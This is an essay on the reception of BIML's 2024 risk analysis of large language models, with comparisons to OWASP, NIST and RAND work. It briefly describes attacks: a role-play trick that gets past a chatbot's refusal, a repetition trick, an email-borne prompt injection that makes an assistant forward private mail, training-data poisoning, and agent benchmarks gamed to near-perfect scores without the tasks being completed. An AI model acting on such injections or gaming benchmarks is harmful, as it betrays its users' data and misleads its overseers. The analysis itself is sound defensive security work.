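# How security experts received the Berryville Institute's 2024 risk analysis of large language models

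## What the 2024 report says and how its analysis works

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) is a small non-profit in Virginia that studies the security of machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. On 24 January 2024 it published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. The report lists 81 things that can go wrong with an LLM or with software that contains one. BIML looked for these risks in how companies design and train the models, and many can occur without an attacker.

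The report has four authors. Gary McGraw worked on neural networks as a student in the 1980s, spent most of his career in software security at Cigital, and returned to machine learning after he retired, as he told Rik Farrow in an interview for the computing association USENIX. Harold Figueroa ran a machine intelligence laboratory at an intelligence contractor, and Richie Bonett is an engineer at the internet company Verisign. Katie McMahon, a former vice-president of the song-identification company Shazam, has worked on sound recognition and music understanding for twenty years. She also holds patents in speech recognition, according to BIML's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), the press release issued with the report.

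### Taking a system apart

Architectural risk analysis reviews a system's design rather than its finished code. The analyst divides the system into components and asks what could go wrong in each one and in the connections between them. BIML first did this for machine learning in general in 2020. The LLM report adapts that work, so the steps are easiest to follow in the older version.

The analysis starts with a diagram of the system. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) drew a generic system as nine components, with arrows showing how information flows. Some components are things, like a dataset or a trained model, and others are processes, like training. To show that the diagram fits a real product, they mapped it onto the neural network behind Google Translate. The raw data are Google's internal collections, which include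 Wikipedia articles and news sites. Dataset assembly pairs sentences in two languages and cuts the words into pieces. The inputs are sentences in one language and the outputs are sentences in the other.

Next, the analysts list what could fail in each component in turn. They label each entry with its component, a number and a name, such as "raw:8:looping", so that engineers can refer to it later. Many entries are questions, such as how an attacker might tamper with the raw data, or what happens if a source changes or disappears. The analysts follow each component's list with controls, which are measures that reduce some of the risks, such as keeping the datasets under version control or locking the training settings once they are chosen.

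The third step is to look at the system as a whole, because some failures only appear between components. In error propagation, for example, a model's output feeds a larger decision, and a mistake that looked harmless when engineers tested the model alone does damage further along. In the last step, McGraw and colleagues used their expert judgement to pick and rank the ten risks from the full list that they believed to be the most serious. They assigned no probabilities or costs to the ten, and another team could reasonably have ranked them differently.

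In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, a set of talk slides, McGraw (2023) gave the number of risks in each part of the system. The examples in the table come from the 2020 text.

| Part of the system | Risks | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | 13 | The source is unreliable, or someone tampers with it |
| Dataset assembly | 8 | A change of text encoding strips the accents from Spanish |
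| Datasets | 7 | The test data look too much like the training data |
| Learning algorithm | 11 | Nobody can reproduce a published result |
| Evaluation | 7 | The model has memorised its training data and fails on anything new |
| Inputs | 5 | An attacker alters an input slightly and gets a wrong answer |
| Model | 5 | A model that a company reuses has hidden behaviour |
| Inference algorithm | 5 | Engineers build a model into a product without knowing how it works |
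| Outputs | 7 | Someone changes the output before it reaches the user |
| The system as a whole | 10 | Users trust the model too much to notice an attack |

These add up to 78. One slide ties the 78 risks to ten components, which has caused some confusion, because the drawing has nine. The tenth is the system-wide group, and that is not a component. (The 78 is slightly soft as well. Two entries under the inference algorithm share the number 3, so anyone who counts every label in the 2020 text will get to 79.)

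### From machine learning in general to LLMs

BIML says the 2024 analysis is meant to show how the 78 general risks can be adapted to one kind of machine learning and to describe the risks of LLMs in detail. The total rose only from 78 to 81, which doesn't reflect how much changed.

The ranking changed a lot between 2020 and 2024. In 2020, adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs in the table above, ranked first. Data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data, ranked second, and both risks require an attacker. In 2024, the top risk was recursive pollution, BIML's name for wrong model output returning to the training data of later models. The 2020 list included an early form of this risk, "raw:8:looping", as one of thirteen raw-data risks, but it was not in the top ten.

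The other change is who can act on the list. The 2020 controls suit a reader who runs the whole process, from collecting data to putting the model into service. Hardly anyone who works with LLMs does. McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024), in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, put the cost of building an LLM from scratch at around $100 million. (McGraw's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 was $63 million, which he told Farrow he got by "fishing around a lot".) So most organisations build their applications on a foundation model, a large pre-trained model for which somebody else has already made the important decisions.

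### What the vendor keeps closed

BIML uses "black box" for the parts of an LLM whose design decisions the vendor makes and does not disclose. It places 23 of the 81 risks (28%) in the black box. According to the summary of the report in jmason.ie's weblog entry *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), BIML considers understanding and managing those 23 risks the biggest challenge in using LLMs securely.

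In *Q&A*, a podcast interview on the security news site Decipher, McGraw said that four of the nine components had gone into the box. He listed three decisions rather than naming the components: which training set to use, how to divide it, and what analysis to use to decide whether training is finished. In the 2020 drawing, the first two decisions fall under datasets and the third under evaluation.

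In his conversation with Farrow, McGraw described three stages in making a large language model. First, the network processes an enormous amount of text and learns what tends to follow what, without anyone marking its guesses right or wrong. In the second stage, fine-tuning, people supply inputs together with the outputs they want, and further training shifts the network towards those outputs. Third, the vendor writes prompts, which are instructions that steer the model in conversation without changing the network deeply. Customers see the combined result but usually not the details of any stage.

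Customers can add some training of their own, but McGraw explained in TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* that this does not remove the underlying risks, and that open-source models carry them too. Including open-source models fits a little awkwardly with the definition of the black box as what the vendor hides. McGraw and colleagues themselves welcomed OLMo, a project that has released the data, tools and models from every step of building an LLM. Publishing bad training data does not fix them, so the risk remains, but customers of such a model can inspect the data, which BIML says they cannot do with the big commercial models.

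### The risks at the top of the list

BIML ranked ten of the 81 above the rest. McGraw and Farrow talked through seven of them, in this order:

- Recursive pollution: models' mistakes get onto the internet and from there into the training data of later models.
- Data debt: training sets are too big to check, so whatever is wrong in them ends up in the model.
- Improper use: people apply a predictor of words to work that is not about predicting words. Farrow's example was medicine.
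- Prompt manipulation: a user words a request so that the model does something its builder tried to prevent.
- Poison in the data: the text that vendors collect includes harmful material, for instance from the message board 4chan.
- Data ownership: writers and companies believe that vendors trained on their work, and that others can get it back out of the model.
- Encoding integrity: a model can pick up a bias from the way its data turn into a form it can process, and LLMs largely build that form for themselves.

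Of the seven risks, only prompt manipulation requires someone trying to misuse the model. McGraw's example was a chatbot that refused to talk like a pirate until he asked it to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The other six risks come mainly from how people designed or trained the system. They exist whether or not anyone attacks it, though attackers can make some of them worse.

Improper use is the most debatable entry because it relies on McGraw's 2024 view that LLMs do not reason and only predict the next words. A reader who rejects that view will want to judge each use by how well the model performs.

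The concern about data debt is better supported because training sets are so large. McGraw has given the size of a training set as 1.4 trillion data points in one interview and 14 trillion examples in another, and nobody is going to read that much data. How the bad data affects the finished model is harder to establish. The obvious experiment is to train the same model twice, on cleaner and dirtier data, and compare the results, but McGraw told Farrow that nobody does this because training is so expensive.

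### Recursive pollution, from one model to the next

Suppose a chatbot confidently gives the wrong year for a treaty, and someone who runs a history website pastes the answer into a page. Some months later, a company collects that page along with billions of others to train a new model. The collection is too big to check, so nobody notices the mistake, and the new model learns it. If other sites have copied the mistake, the model learns it more firmly because, as McGraw and colleagues describe it, a model trained on the whole internet ends up treating widely repeated claims as facts. People then publish the new model's answers, and the next collection includes them. McGraw usually compares this to the feedback produced when a guitarist stands too close to the amplifier.

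The other problem besides errors, McGraw told Decipher, is that rare material disappears. What a model has learned can be pictured as a bell curve, with common patterns in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. Learning of this kind cuts off the tails, which hold the interesting material, such as the points that medical experts argue about. A model's output therefore contains less unusual material than the text it learned from, and a second model trained on that output will have even less. On this account, a model could lose rare material even if every sentence in its training data were true.

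In 2020, McGraw and colleagues illustrated looping with Google Translate, which had reportedly trained on web pages that it had itself translated. They advised looking for loops in the data and avoiding them, which is reasonable advice for one company with one product. With LLMs, the loop runs through the public web and other companies' models, so no single developer can stop it. In their 2024 article on data, McGraw and colleagues concluded that only companies that had collected their text by 2021 have a copy of the internet without LLM output. They cited research by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues to support the claim that the problem is serious.

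### Regulate the makers first

McGraw admitted to Farrow that it was a little odd for him to be asking for regulation, but the report has a suggestion for regulators on each of the 23 black-box risks. BIML wants rules to apply first to foundation models and only then to the businesses that use them. This order follows from the analysis. If 23 risks lie in decisions that only the vendor can see, users cannot carry out a duty to manage them. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) quotes a passage from the report in which BIML calls it "folly" to control the use of LLMs without controlling their design.

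BIML asks vendors to disclose how they build their models, what data they use, and how the models work. McGraw likes to compare this with the label on a can of food. Vendors would state what went into a model and how they fine-tuned it, and a buyer could then ask why 4chan was included. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* he wanted vendors to list exactly which bad material they had taken from the internet. They may not be able to do that, since BIML itself says the data collections are too large to check. A list of sources would be easier to produce, and it would help customers, who according to the summary on jmason.ie have no useful measures for choosing between foundation models.

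The request to know how the models work is harder to interpret. It could mean the architecture and size of the network, which vendors know. OpenAI used to publish such numbers but stopped with GPT-4. It could also mean why a model gives a particular answer, but a law can't make vendors disclose that because, by McGraw's own account, they don't know either. Farrow asked whether labelling the sources of the data would help explain a model's answers. McGraw said it would give some idea of what the machine had become, but would not explain how it works.

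## How the press and practitioners took it up

Most of the press coverage came within about six weeks of publication, and BIML had sought it. In a press release on 24 January 2024, BIML warned that LLMs "threaten election integrity and democracy" and promised more than 80 risks, "including issues not previously revealed publicly". Seventy-eight risks had been public since 2020, but reporters did not identify the new issues in any of the articles that followed.

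### The first week

Dark Reading, a news site for security professionals, ran its article the same day and led with the black box. It covered BIML's report alongside a new taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also spoke to two people from outside BIML: Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, and Daryan Dehghanpisheh, president of the security company Protect AI. No other outlet did that in early 2024. But neither interviewee assessed BIML's analysis in print. Vassilev talked about terminology and weak defences, and Dehghanpisheh talked about what attackers want.

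Dark Reading's article also blurred BIML's main term, which refers to the vendor's undisclosed design decisions. It attributed more than a quarter of the risks to a "lack of visibility into how artificial intelligence (AI) makes decisions", a different problem that disclosure by vendors wouldn't solve.

A post for chief information security officers in the National Law Review quoted that phrase as BIML's finding, although the words were Dark Reading's. The writer had seen at least part of the report, because the post includes a passage that Dark Reading hadn't used and gives the length as 28 pages. Still, security chiefs who read only the post got a slightly inaccurate, second-hand version of the central finding.

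Decipher's news article came out the same week and focused on recursive pollution, regulation and what BIML calls data feudalism, in which the companies that collected the web's text early stop sharing it and newcomers can't gather enough to build their own models. Decipher compared the call for regulation with what governments were already doing, and noted that President Biden's executive order on AI barely addressed LLMs or private data collections. McGraw was the article's only source, but Decipher went further than he did in predicting that models outside the big companies would "likely starve to death soon" for lack of data. An outside researcher might well have disagreed with that prediction. McGraw and his co-authors themselves welcomed one such model, OLMo, in their article on data later that year.

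### Longer conversations

McGraw had more time on podcasts, where the hosts mostly helped him explain the analysis. Dennis Fisher, who interviewed him for Decipher, came closest to a hard question when he asked whether anyone had a way around recursive pollution or whether it was too late. McGraw replied that someone would have to train foundation models on material with nothing wrong in it, and would then have to decide what was right and wrong. His answer comes close to saying that there is no practical remedy, but Fisher moved on to data feudalism.

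Paul Roberts hosted McGraw on The Security Ledger's *Episode 256* (2024) on 21 February. The episode's title used both terms BIML had coined, recursive pollution and data feudalism. The episode also discussed how organisations that want to use LLMs can protect themselves, a practical question the first articles had mostly not addressed.

Esther Ajao and Shaun Sutner, who host TechTarget's podcast and cover AI for business readers, produced the only write-up that picked up the election warning from the press release. McGraw told TechTarget that models trained on both reliable and unreliable web text could produce false and malicious information about the 2024 election. The worry is fair, but it has little to do with the report's argument about design, since someone could also use a model trained on entirely reliable data to write election lies.

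The most demanding interview, *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), appeared on 7 March in *;login:*, USENIX's magazine. Rik Farrow had read the report and went through particular passages with McGraw. He began with "auto-associative predictive generators", BIML's description of LLMs, and said that as the editor he would have asked for an explanation. He then explained the phrase himself, saying that the network learns without supervision and that its output is a prediction of the most likely next word. McGraw responded by listing things LLMs don't do, such as understand or reason, and didn't defend the phrase.

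Farrow asked where BIML had got its figures for GPT-4, a cost of $63 million and 1.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). After the "fishing around" answer, McGraw added that BIML knew "people and people who know people". As a published source, he cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had given an average of at least $100 million in the *Wall Street Journal*. Readers can't check the $63 million figure because it comes from private contacts. This does little to weaken BIML's argument, since hardly anyone can afford to build an LLM at either price.

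The other number, 1.4 trillion, is less reliable. In the interview it is a count of word pairs, then of parameters, then of data points, and then of parameters again. Parameters and training examples are different quantities, and McGraw kept them apart on Decipher's podcast, where he put the number of connections in the network at 1.7 trillion. Farrow also mentioned a 70-billion-parameter model that took 1.7 million hours of computing on graphics chips. McGraw identified it as Google's PaLM 2, but Meta published those figures for its Llama 2. None of this affects the 81 risks, but it suggests that readers should treat the numbers in BIML's interviews as rough.

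Farrow also had trouble with a larger point. He suggested training an LLM on Virginia state law, and McGraw told him that this would be far too little text, "a data puddle". Farrow later admitted that he had missed this point even though he had read it. McGraw said that BIML had tried to make the report "graspable by normals", but Farrow, a consultant for forty years, needed McGraw to explain it.

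McGraw had been vague on Decipher about what the black box contains. A diagram printed with the interview places four components inside it: dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation.

McGraw and Farrow largely agreed on the substance, and Farrow called the food-label idea for regulation "Excellent". Neither Farrow nor Fisher asked how the four authors had chosen their top ten, an obvious question about a ranking that relies on judgement.

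### One author speaks for four

McGraw gave all of these interviews. The press release quoted only him, so reporters started with him, and none of them quoted McMahon, Figueroa or Bonett. The press release describes McMahon as a former president of Native Voice, and McGraw introduced her to Farrow in two sentences. She doesn't seem to have given an interview or talk about the report. She was the only new author since the 2020 analysis, which had Victor Shepardson instead, so a reporter who wanted to know what had changed between the two analyses had a good reason to call her.

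BIML also sponsors the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, and McGraw hosts that too.

### A keynote and a recommendation

Academic security researchers heard about the report at the 2024 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), where McGraw gave the second keynote. *Stacking up the LLM Risks* (McGraw, 2024) covered the top ten risks, then the 23 black-box risks, described in the abstract as "screaming out for regulation", and finally all 81. The invitation shows that the organisers thought the work worth hearing, but nobody had to check the analysis, as peer reviewers would, before McGraw presented it.

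The biography published with McGraw's abstract lists the advisory boards he sits on, including those of Calypso AI, Irius Risk and Red Sift. *;login:* printed the same list, but Dark Reading and Decipher's news article left it out. When McGraw used Red Sift's product as an example on Decipher's podcast, he volunteered that he advised the company. Readers of a warning about AI security may want to know about these ties, though the ties don't make the analysis wrong.

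Among practitioners, the report also spread by recommendation. On 15 July 2024, almost six months after publication, the weblog jmason.ie linked to it, crediting Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, for the find. The entry reproduces the report's summary and adds one sentence of opinion, that the report is "excellent as a baseline for security assessment of LLM-driven systems". BIML also uses the word "baseline" for what the report offers. The entry doesn't describe anyone using the report's list of risks to assess a real system.

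### BIML's standing in 2026

Two years later, in April 2026, Sharon Goldman of *Fortune* sat in on a meeting near Washington about how to secure AI. *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) described BIML as one of seven groups that help set the rules organisations around the world follow, alongside much larger ones such as NIST and the software security community OWASP. Rob van der Veer, a founder of OWASP's AI Exchange, led the session. Vassilev was quoted again, on the need to keep updating defences.

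At the meeting, McGraw argued that current benchmarks measure how well AI systems perform security tasks, and that companies shouldn't mistake this for how secure the systems are. Goldman recalled a warning McGraw had given in 2019 but didn't mention the 2024 report. Her article is good evidence that people in the field want BIML involved in their discussions, but it doesn't show whether they use the report's 81 risks.

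The same caution applies to praise from Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and widely read writer on security. In *On AI Security*, dated 20 May 2026, Schneier (2026) pasted in the executive summary of a BIML paper, and his only comment was "Good report". That paper is about measuring AI security and came after the LLM analysis. One reader, who posts as "lurker", responded to the paper's opening by arguing that attackers may not need to break into a model's internals when prompts can distort its output more easily. Much of the remaining discussion was about the data company Palantir.

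### What RAND used

RAND, an American policy research organisation, made more practical use of BIML's work. In February 2026, it published *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which gives advice on protecting AI systems of every type and includes a tool that recommends security measures based on a user's answers. Its chapter on threats, *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), uses BIML's taxonomy "as a foundation for organizing adversarial threats".

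The taxonomy in question is BIML's 2019 list of attacks. It has six patterns, which RAND describes as follows:

- input manipulation
- data poisoning
- model tampering
- inversion, which recovers sensitive inputs
- data extraction
- model extraction

An attacker carries out every one of these. RAND's reference is to "A Taxonomy of ML Attacks" by Shepardson and colleagues. Shepardson also co-wrote BIML's 2019 article in the magazine *Computer* with McGraw and others. The reading list in RAND's Appendix D describes the taxonomy as foundational and includes neither the 2020 analysis nor the 2024 one.

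RAND matched each security measure to the threats it would reduce. According to RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, the researchers then calculated a weighted sum of the OWASP and BIML threats and listed the measures by how much risk they could remove. BIML's share of the resulting tables looks small. In RAND's *Operate*, the table for AI that a company builds into its internal products has 23 measures. RAND matched all 23 to at least one OWASP threat and three to a BIML threat.

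RAND's scoring method probably explains better than scope why its guide doesn't list the 2024 report. RAND rates each threat partly by how difficult the attack is to carry out, and recursive pollution has no attacker, so there is no difficulty to rate. The report is also narrower than the guide, since it covers only LLMs and the guide covers images, audio and scientific data as well as text. But RAND didn't list BIML's 2020 analysis either, and that one covers machine learning in general.

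That July, a separate RAND team took an approach much closer to BIML's. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) set out to move beyond attack taxonomies. They divided generative AI systems into components, from training data to user interfaces, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. They found that training data carried the greatest overall risk and that many weaknesses were only partly fixable because they came from the data, the architecture or the training objectives. BIML had made similar arguments in 2024, but RAND's summary doesn't credit BIML, so the two groups may have reached their conclusions independently.

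## How the report compares with the OWASP and NIST lists

BIML objected to attack-centric security, which starts from known attacks, four years before it analyzed LLMs. McGraw and colleagues began their 2020 analysis by describing the 1990s, when hackers kept finding bugs in software, the press reported each one, and companies fixed them one at a time. Hardly anyone asked why the software was so bad. Security practitioners came to call this approach "penetrate and patch", and McGraw and colleagues thought machine learning was going the same way.

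### The argument, step by step

BIML first claims that a system can be insecure even without an attacker. In 2020 it divided its top ten risks into those that come from an attacker's deliberate actions and those that come from design flaws, which emerge "when engineers with good intentions screw things up". Going by its descriptions, six of the risks involve an attacker. Three don't, namely results that nobody can reproduce, overfitting and badly encoded data. Untrustworthy data may or may not involve one.

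This is also why McGraw dislikes the field's usual name, "adversarial machine learning". In his 2023 slides, he objected that it implies an attacker is doing the hard part, and he prefers "machine learning security". The name affects what people record, because someone who catalogues adversaries has no reason to include a model that learned false facts from a carelessly written website.

Whether false facts are a security problem is debatable. BIML argues that they are, because an unreliable, fragile system cannot be secure. A reader who counts only attacks as security problems will reject that argument and call recursive pollution a quality problem.

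A list of attacks contains only what somebody has already found. McGraw told Farrow about a trick in which a user enters the word "poem" a thousand times and the model loses the behavior it learned late in training. Before anyone tried this, no tester's list included it, so a model could have passed every test on the list and still been vulnerable to it.

So passing the tests doesn't show that a system is secure. McGraw compares this to penetration testing, in which a company pays people to try to break into its systems. If they fail, that shows only that those people found no hole with the methods and time they had. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he told Farrow, and he thinks the same of red teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. The White House's plan to have hackers attack AI systems at the DEF CON conference made him angry. He called red teaming models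 to see if they are safe "a crock of shit" and asked Farrow to print that.

McGraw's logic is sound, and milder critics share much of it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that people treat red teaming as a cure-all when it is only a small part of the tools they should use, but it still supports the practice. McGraw's argument doesn't make a test that finds a hole any less useful, and BIML itself published a list of attacks in 2019 and later mapped known attacks onto its own diagram.

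### Ten risks for people who build applications

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the most serious security risks in software built on LLMs. According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the latest edition. It is written for developers, software architects, security teams and chief information security officers, and includes attack scenarios and ways to address each risk. Most of these readers use somebody else's model, so advice on training one would be of little use.

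OWASP released the first edition in 2023, before BIML's LLM report. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the changes since. The 2025 edition dropped model theft and added two risks. One was leakage of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The other was weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which many applications store documents for a model to look up. The 2026 edition, published in August, kept all ten categories but changed the order of eight.

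The 2026 order, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives it, is:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (the new name for system prompt leakage)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

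In the OWASP (2026) press release, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, said this was the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of real incidents. BIML's ranking rests only on the judgement of four people. But incident data over-represent harm that somebody notices and reports. If a new model is slightly worse because older models' mistakes were in its training data, there is no single event to report, so recursive pollution is unlikely to rise in a ranking like this, however serious it is.

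### NIST's map of attacks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* is closer to a reference book. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published the 2023 edition in early January 2024, a few weeks before BIML's report. The March 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) added authors from the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. The NIST document is voluntary guidance, meant to give a common vocabulary to people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems and to the writers of later standards.

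NIST's "Adversarial Machine Learning" first separates AI that makes predictions from AI that generates content. It then classifies each attack by the stage at which it happens (training or deployment) and by what the attacker wants, can control, and knows about the system. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results, or get private information out of it. For generative AI there is a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the restrictions the system's owner has set.

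An attacker could send an email with instructions that make the LLM in the recipient's email program forward private emails to the attacker. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The attack happens during deployment, its goal is to obtain private information, and the attacker controls a document that the model reads.

All the headings except the stage and the type of system describe the attacker, so a risk without an attacker doesn't fit. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can cause failures such as inaccuracy without an adversary, but they put those flaws outside the scope of their work.

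NIST and BIML use "black box" differently, which can confuse people who read both documents. NIST calls an attack black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, whereas BIML's term refers to the customer's lack of knowledge about it.

### Matching five of BIML's risks

The table lists the closest OWASP and NIST entries for four of BIML's top-ranked risks and for the opacity behind its 23 black-box risks. The matches are approximate because the three groups define their terms differently.

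| BIML's risk | Nearest OWASP entry (2026 rank) | Nearest NIST entry (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt manipulation | Prompt injection (1) | Direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection |
| Poison in the data | Data and model poisoning (5), if someone planted it | Data poisoning, if someone planted it |
| Recursive pollution | None | None |
| Improper use | Excessive agency (3) or misinformation (7), in part | None |
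| Black-box opacity | Supply chain (4), in part | No attack class, but the authors discuss undisclosed training data |

Prompt manipulation is easy to match across the lists. OWASP's 2025 definition covers any prompt that changes the model's behaviour in an unintended way, even without an attacker. NIST traces the problem to the design of LLMs, which receive instructions and data through the same channel and can mistake one for the other. It compares this to SQL injection, a flaw that has let attackers slip commands into databases for decades.

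BIML counts data as poisoned whether somebody has manipulated it or it was bad from the start, while OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* and NIST's entry cover only manipulated data. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a training set that consists of a list of web addresses. An attacker buys one of the domains and replaces the page. As a defence, the publisher of the list can issue a cryptographic hash of each page, a kind of fingerprint, so that whoever downloads the page can check that it hasn't changed. This would catch the swapped page, but not a page from 4chan that was just as bad when the publisher took the fingerprint.

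The closest match to recursive pollution is abuse attacks, a category in the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy. NIST's news release said that in these attacks somebody inserts false information into a source such as a web page, and an AI then absorbs it. If a saboteur had changed the treaty's year on the history website to mislead a model, that would be an abuse attack, but NIST has no category for an owner who pasted the wrong year in from a chatbot, even though the page and its effect on the next model are the same. OWASP's misinformation entry covers false answers that reach users, while BIML is concerned with what happens to those answers afterwards.

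Improper use, in BIML's sense, means choosing an LLM for a job it isn't suited to, for example in a hospital. The nearest OWASP entry is misinformation if doctors believe the model's wrong diagnosis, or excessive agency if the hospital lets the model order drugs by itself. NIST's "misuse" is a different risk because it involves deliberately getting around restrictions, while BIML's improper user means well.

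OWASP addresses opacity in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, its entry on components from other companies, where it describes models as binary black boxes. Vassilev and colleagues note that few developers of foundation models publish key details about their training data, and that users may not be able to audit a model's weights as they can often audit open-source software. So NIST recognizes the problem that BIML wants regulators to fix, but lists it among the difficulties and doesn't develop it further.

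### A difference of degree

The table supports BIML's complaint about NIST, whose taxonomy leaves out risks without an attacker on purpose. (It also flatters BIML a little, because three of the five rows are risks that need no attacker. BIML's remaining risks include many that do, such as data extraction, and there the overlap would be larger.)

The complaint fits OWASP less well, because its list includes misinformation and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools or permissions than is safe. Neither is an attack. An attacker can exploit excessive agency, but the developer creates it. Bargury's advice to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts" is about design. NIST gives some design advice too. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that developers assume prompt injection is possible and, for example, divide the work among several LLMs with different permissions. Both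 documents focus more on attacks than BIML's does, but the remedies they propose are often about design.

None of the seven top-ranked BIML risks that McGraw and Farrow discussed is about giving a model tools and permissions, which OWASP calls "excessive agency", though improper use comes close. This is partly because BIML made its ranking in January 2024. Excessive agency rose to third place on OWASP's list as applications gave models more tools, according to Real Python.

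There is little sign that OWASP or NIST drew on BIML's work. OWASP says it has mapped its 2026 list to NIST's framework, the MITRE ATLAS and CWE catalogues, and its own list for AI agents, but doesn't mention BIML. The references in NIST's 2025 edition have no entry under the institute's name, though there could be one under McGraw's.

### Would NIST declare a system secure?

In his sharpest remark about NIST, McGraw told Farrow that it had been "piling up the attacks" and believed it could try the known ones on a new system, find nothing and declare the system secure. He didn't name a document or a person.

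Vassilev, one of NIST's authors, had already expressed quite a different view in January 2024, in the same Dark Reading article that covered BIML's report. He said that "practically all the mitigations that are out there are limited and incomplete", and he expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other for some time. Someone with that view seems unlikely to approve a system because the known attacks had failed.

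The 2025 edition is even further from McGraw's description. Vassilev and colleagues write that a defence has to work against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and that new defences often look powerful until somebody tries a different attack. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there is a prompt that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. They conclude that organisations may need "measures beyond adversarial testing", which is more or less McGraw's point. They still recommend the testing, because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack too much trouble for some attackers. They deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, so the edition sets no pass mark.

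McGraw couldn't have read in March 2024 what NIST published a year later, but his remark was already wrong about what NIST's authors believed. It is more reasonable as a worry about how readers use lists. Real Python reports that security teams use OWASP's ten risks as a coverage checklist for red teaming, and a manager who sees all ten ticked may well conclude that the product is secure, whatever OWASP intended.

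### RAND starts from the weakness

The RAND study of July 2026 helps show whether anyone outside BIML finds the design-level approach useful. Alhajjar and colleagues identified their 31 classes of vulnerability by examining the model's internals, specifically tokenization (the step that cuts text into pieces) and the layers of the network.

The RAND researchers recommend treating some of these as "structural risks rather than patchable bugs". A programmer can't fix a structural weakness by replacing a faulty line of code, and the weakness can persist from one version of a model to the next. The researchers advise managing it with safeguards in the architecture, limits on how people operate the system, and monitoring. They also want developers to assess risk component by component during design, as BIML does.

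RAND still considers attackers, though. A vulnerability is something an adversary can exploit, and the researchers discuss at length how that happens, for instance through the text a model retrieves while it works. They also recommend adversarial prompting as part of security testing. The study is good support for taking a model apart to look for risks, but it doesn't justify McGraw's contempt for red teaming.

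### From attacks to benchmarks

*No Security Meter for AI* (May 2026), the BIML paper that Schneier recommended, applies BIML's argument to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. A security benchmark is a fixed list of tests, so a good score has the same weakness as a clean penetration test. BIML adds that publishing a benchmark can spoil it. The questions can end up in training data, and the next model may do well because it has seen them before.

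BIML's best evidence is a finding by UC Berkeley researchers that eight of the most prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on those scores. But the benchmarks measure whether an agent can do a job, so the finding doesn't prove that a sound security test is impossible.

The paper also repeats McGraw's point from the April meeting that a model can be good at security tasks without being secure. It compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when the industry focused on penetration testing and on buffer overflows, a common type of bug. BIML says most security people today are still talking about prompt injection and red teaming. OWASP's list from that August partly supports this, since prompt injection is still at the top, but excessive agency ranks third,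 which suggests that people have started to look at design.

NIST is unhappy with benchmarks too, and would like better, standardised ones, because the lack of reliable benchmarks routinely makes it impossible to compare results on defences. BIML doesn't think there will ever be a meter for AI security. It points out that software companies faced the same problem and moved from penetration testing to analysing code and designs, and then to standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model, which cover how software is made. BIML expects something similar to work for AI, and in the meantime it wants developers to clean up their training data and adopt good assurance processes.

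That is sensible advice, but a process standard measures what a company does, and a company can do everything on the list and still release a model that is easy to attack.

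## Objections to design-level analysis and the replies

Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of BIML's report. Most of the objections that apply to it come from discussions of other subjects, such as secure design in general or OWASP's list. The lack of critiques is only weak evidence that the report is right, since most of the people who covered it were interviewing McGraw.

### Attacks that nobody foresaw

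The broadest objection is to secure design in general. Jeremiah Grossman (2026), in *AI Security will be Bolted On*, argues that designers can't defend against attack techniques that don't exist yet. The engineers who built the underlying technologies didn't anticipate buffer overflows, SQL injection or the other techniques he lists. Researchers still find flaws in encryption algorithms years after their formal approval. Grossman doesn't think these engineers were careless, because the knowledge they needed didn't exist yet. Security teams learn what matters after release, from research and breaches, so some AI security will always come late. Because budgets are finite, he wants companies to spend on whatever causes real losses.

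Grossman doesn't mention BIML. His post is on the website of his company, Root Evidence, and ends by offering businesses a free preview of its Evidence Scan product. This commercial interest is a reason to check his argument, but not to dismiss it.

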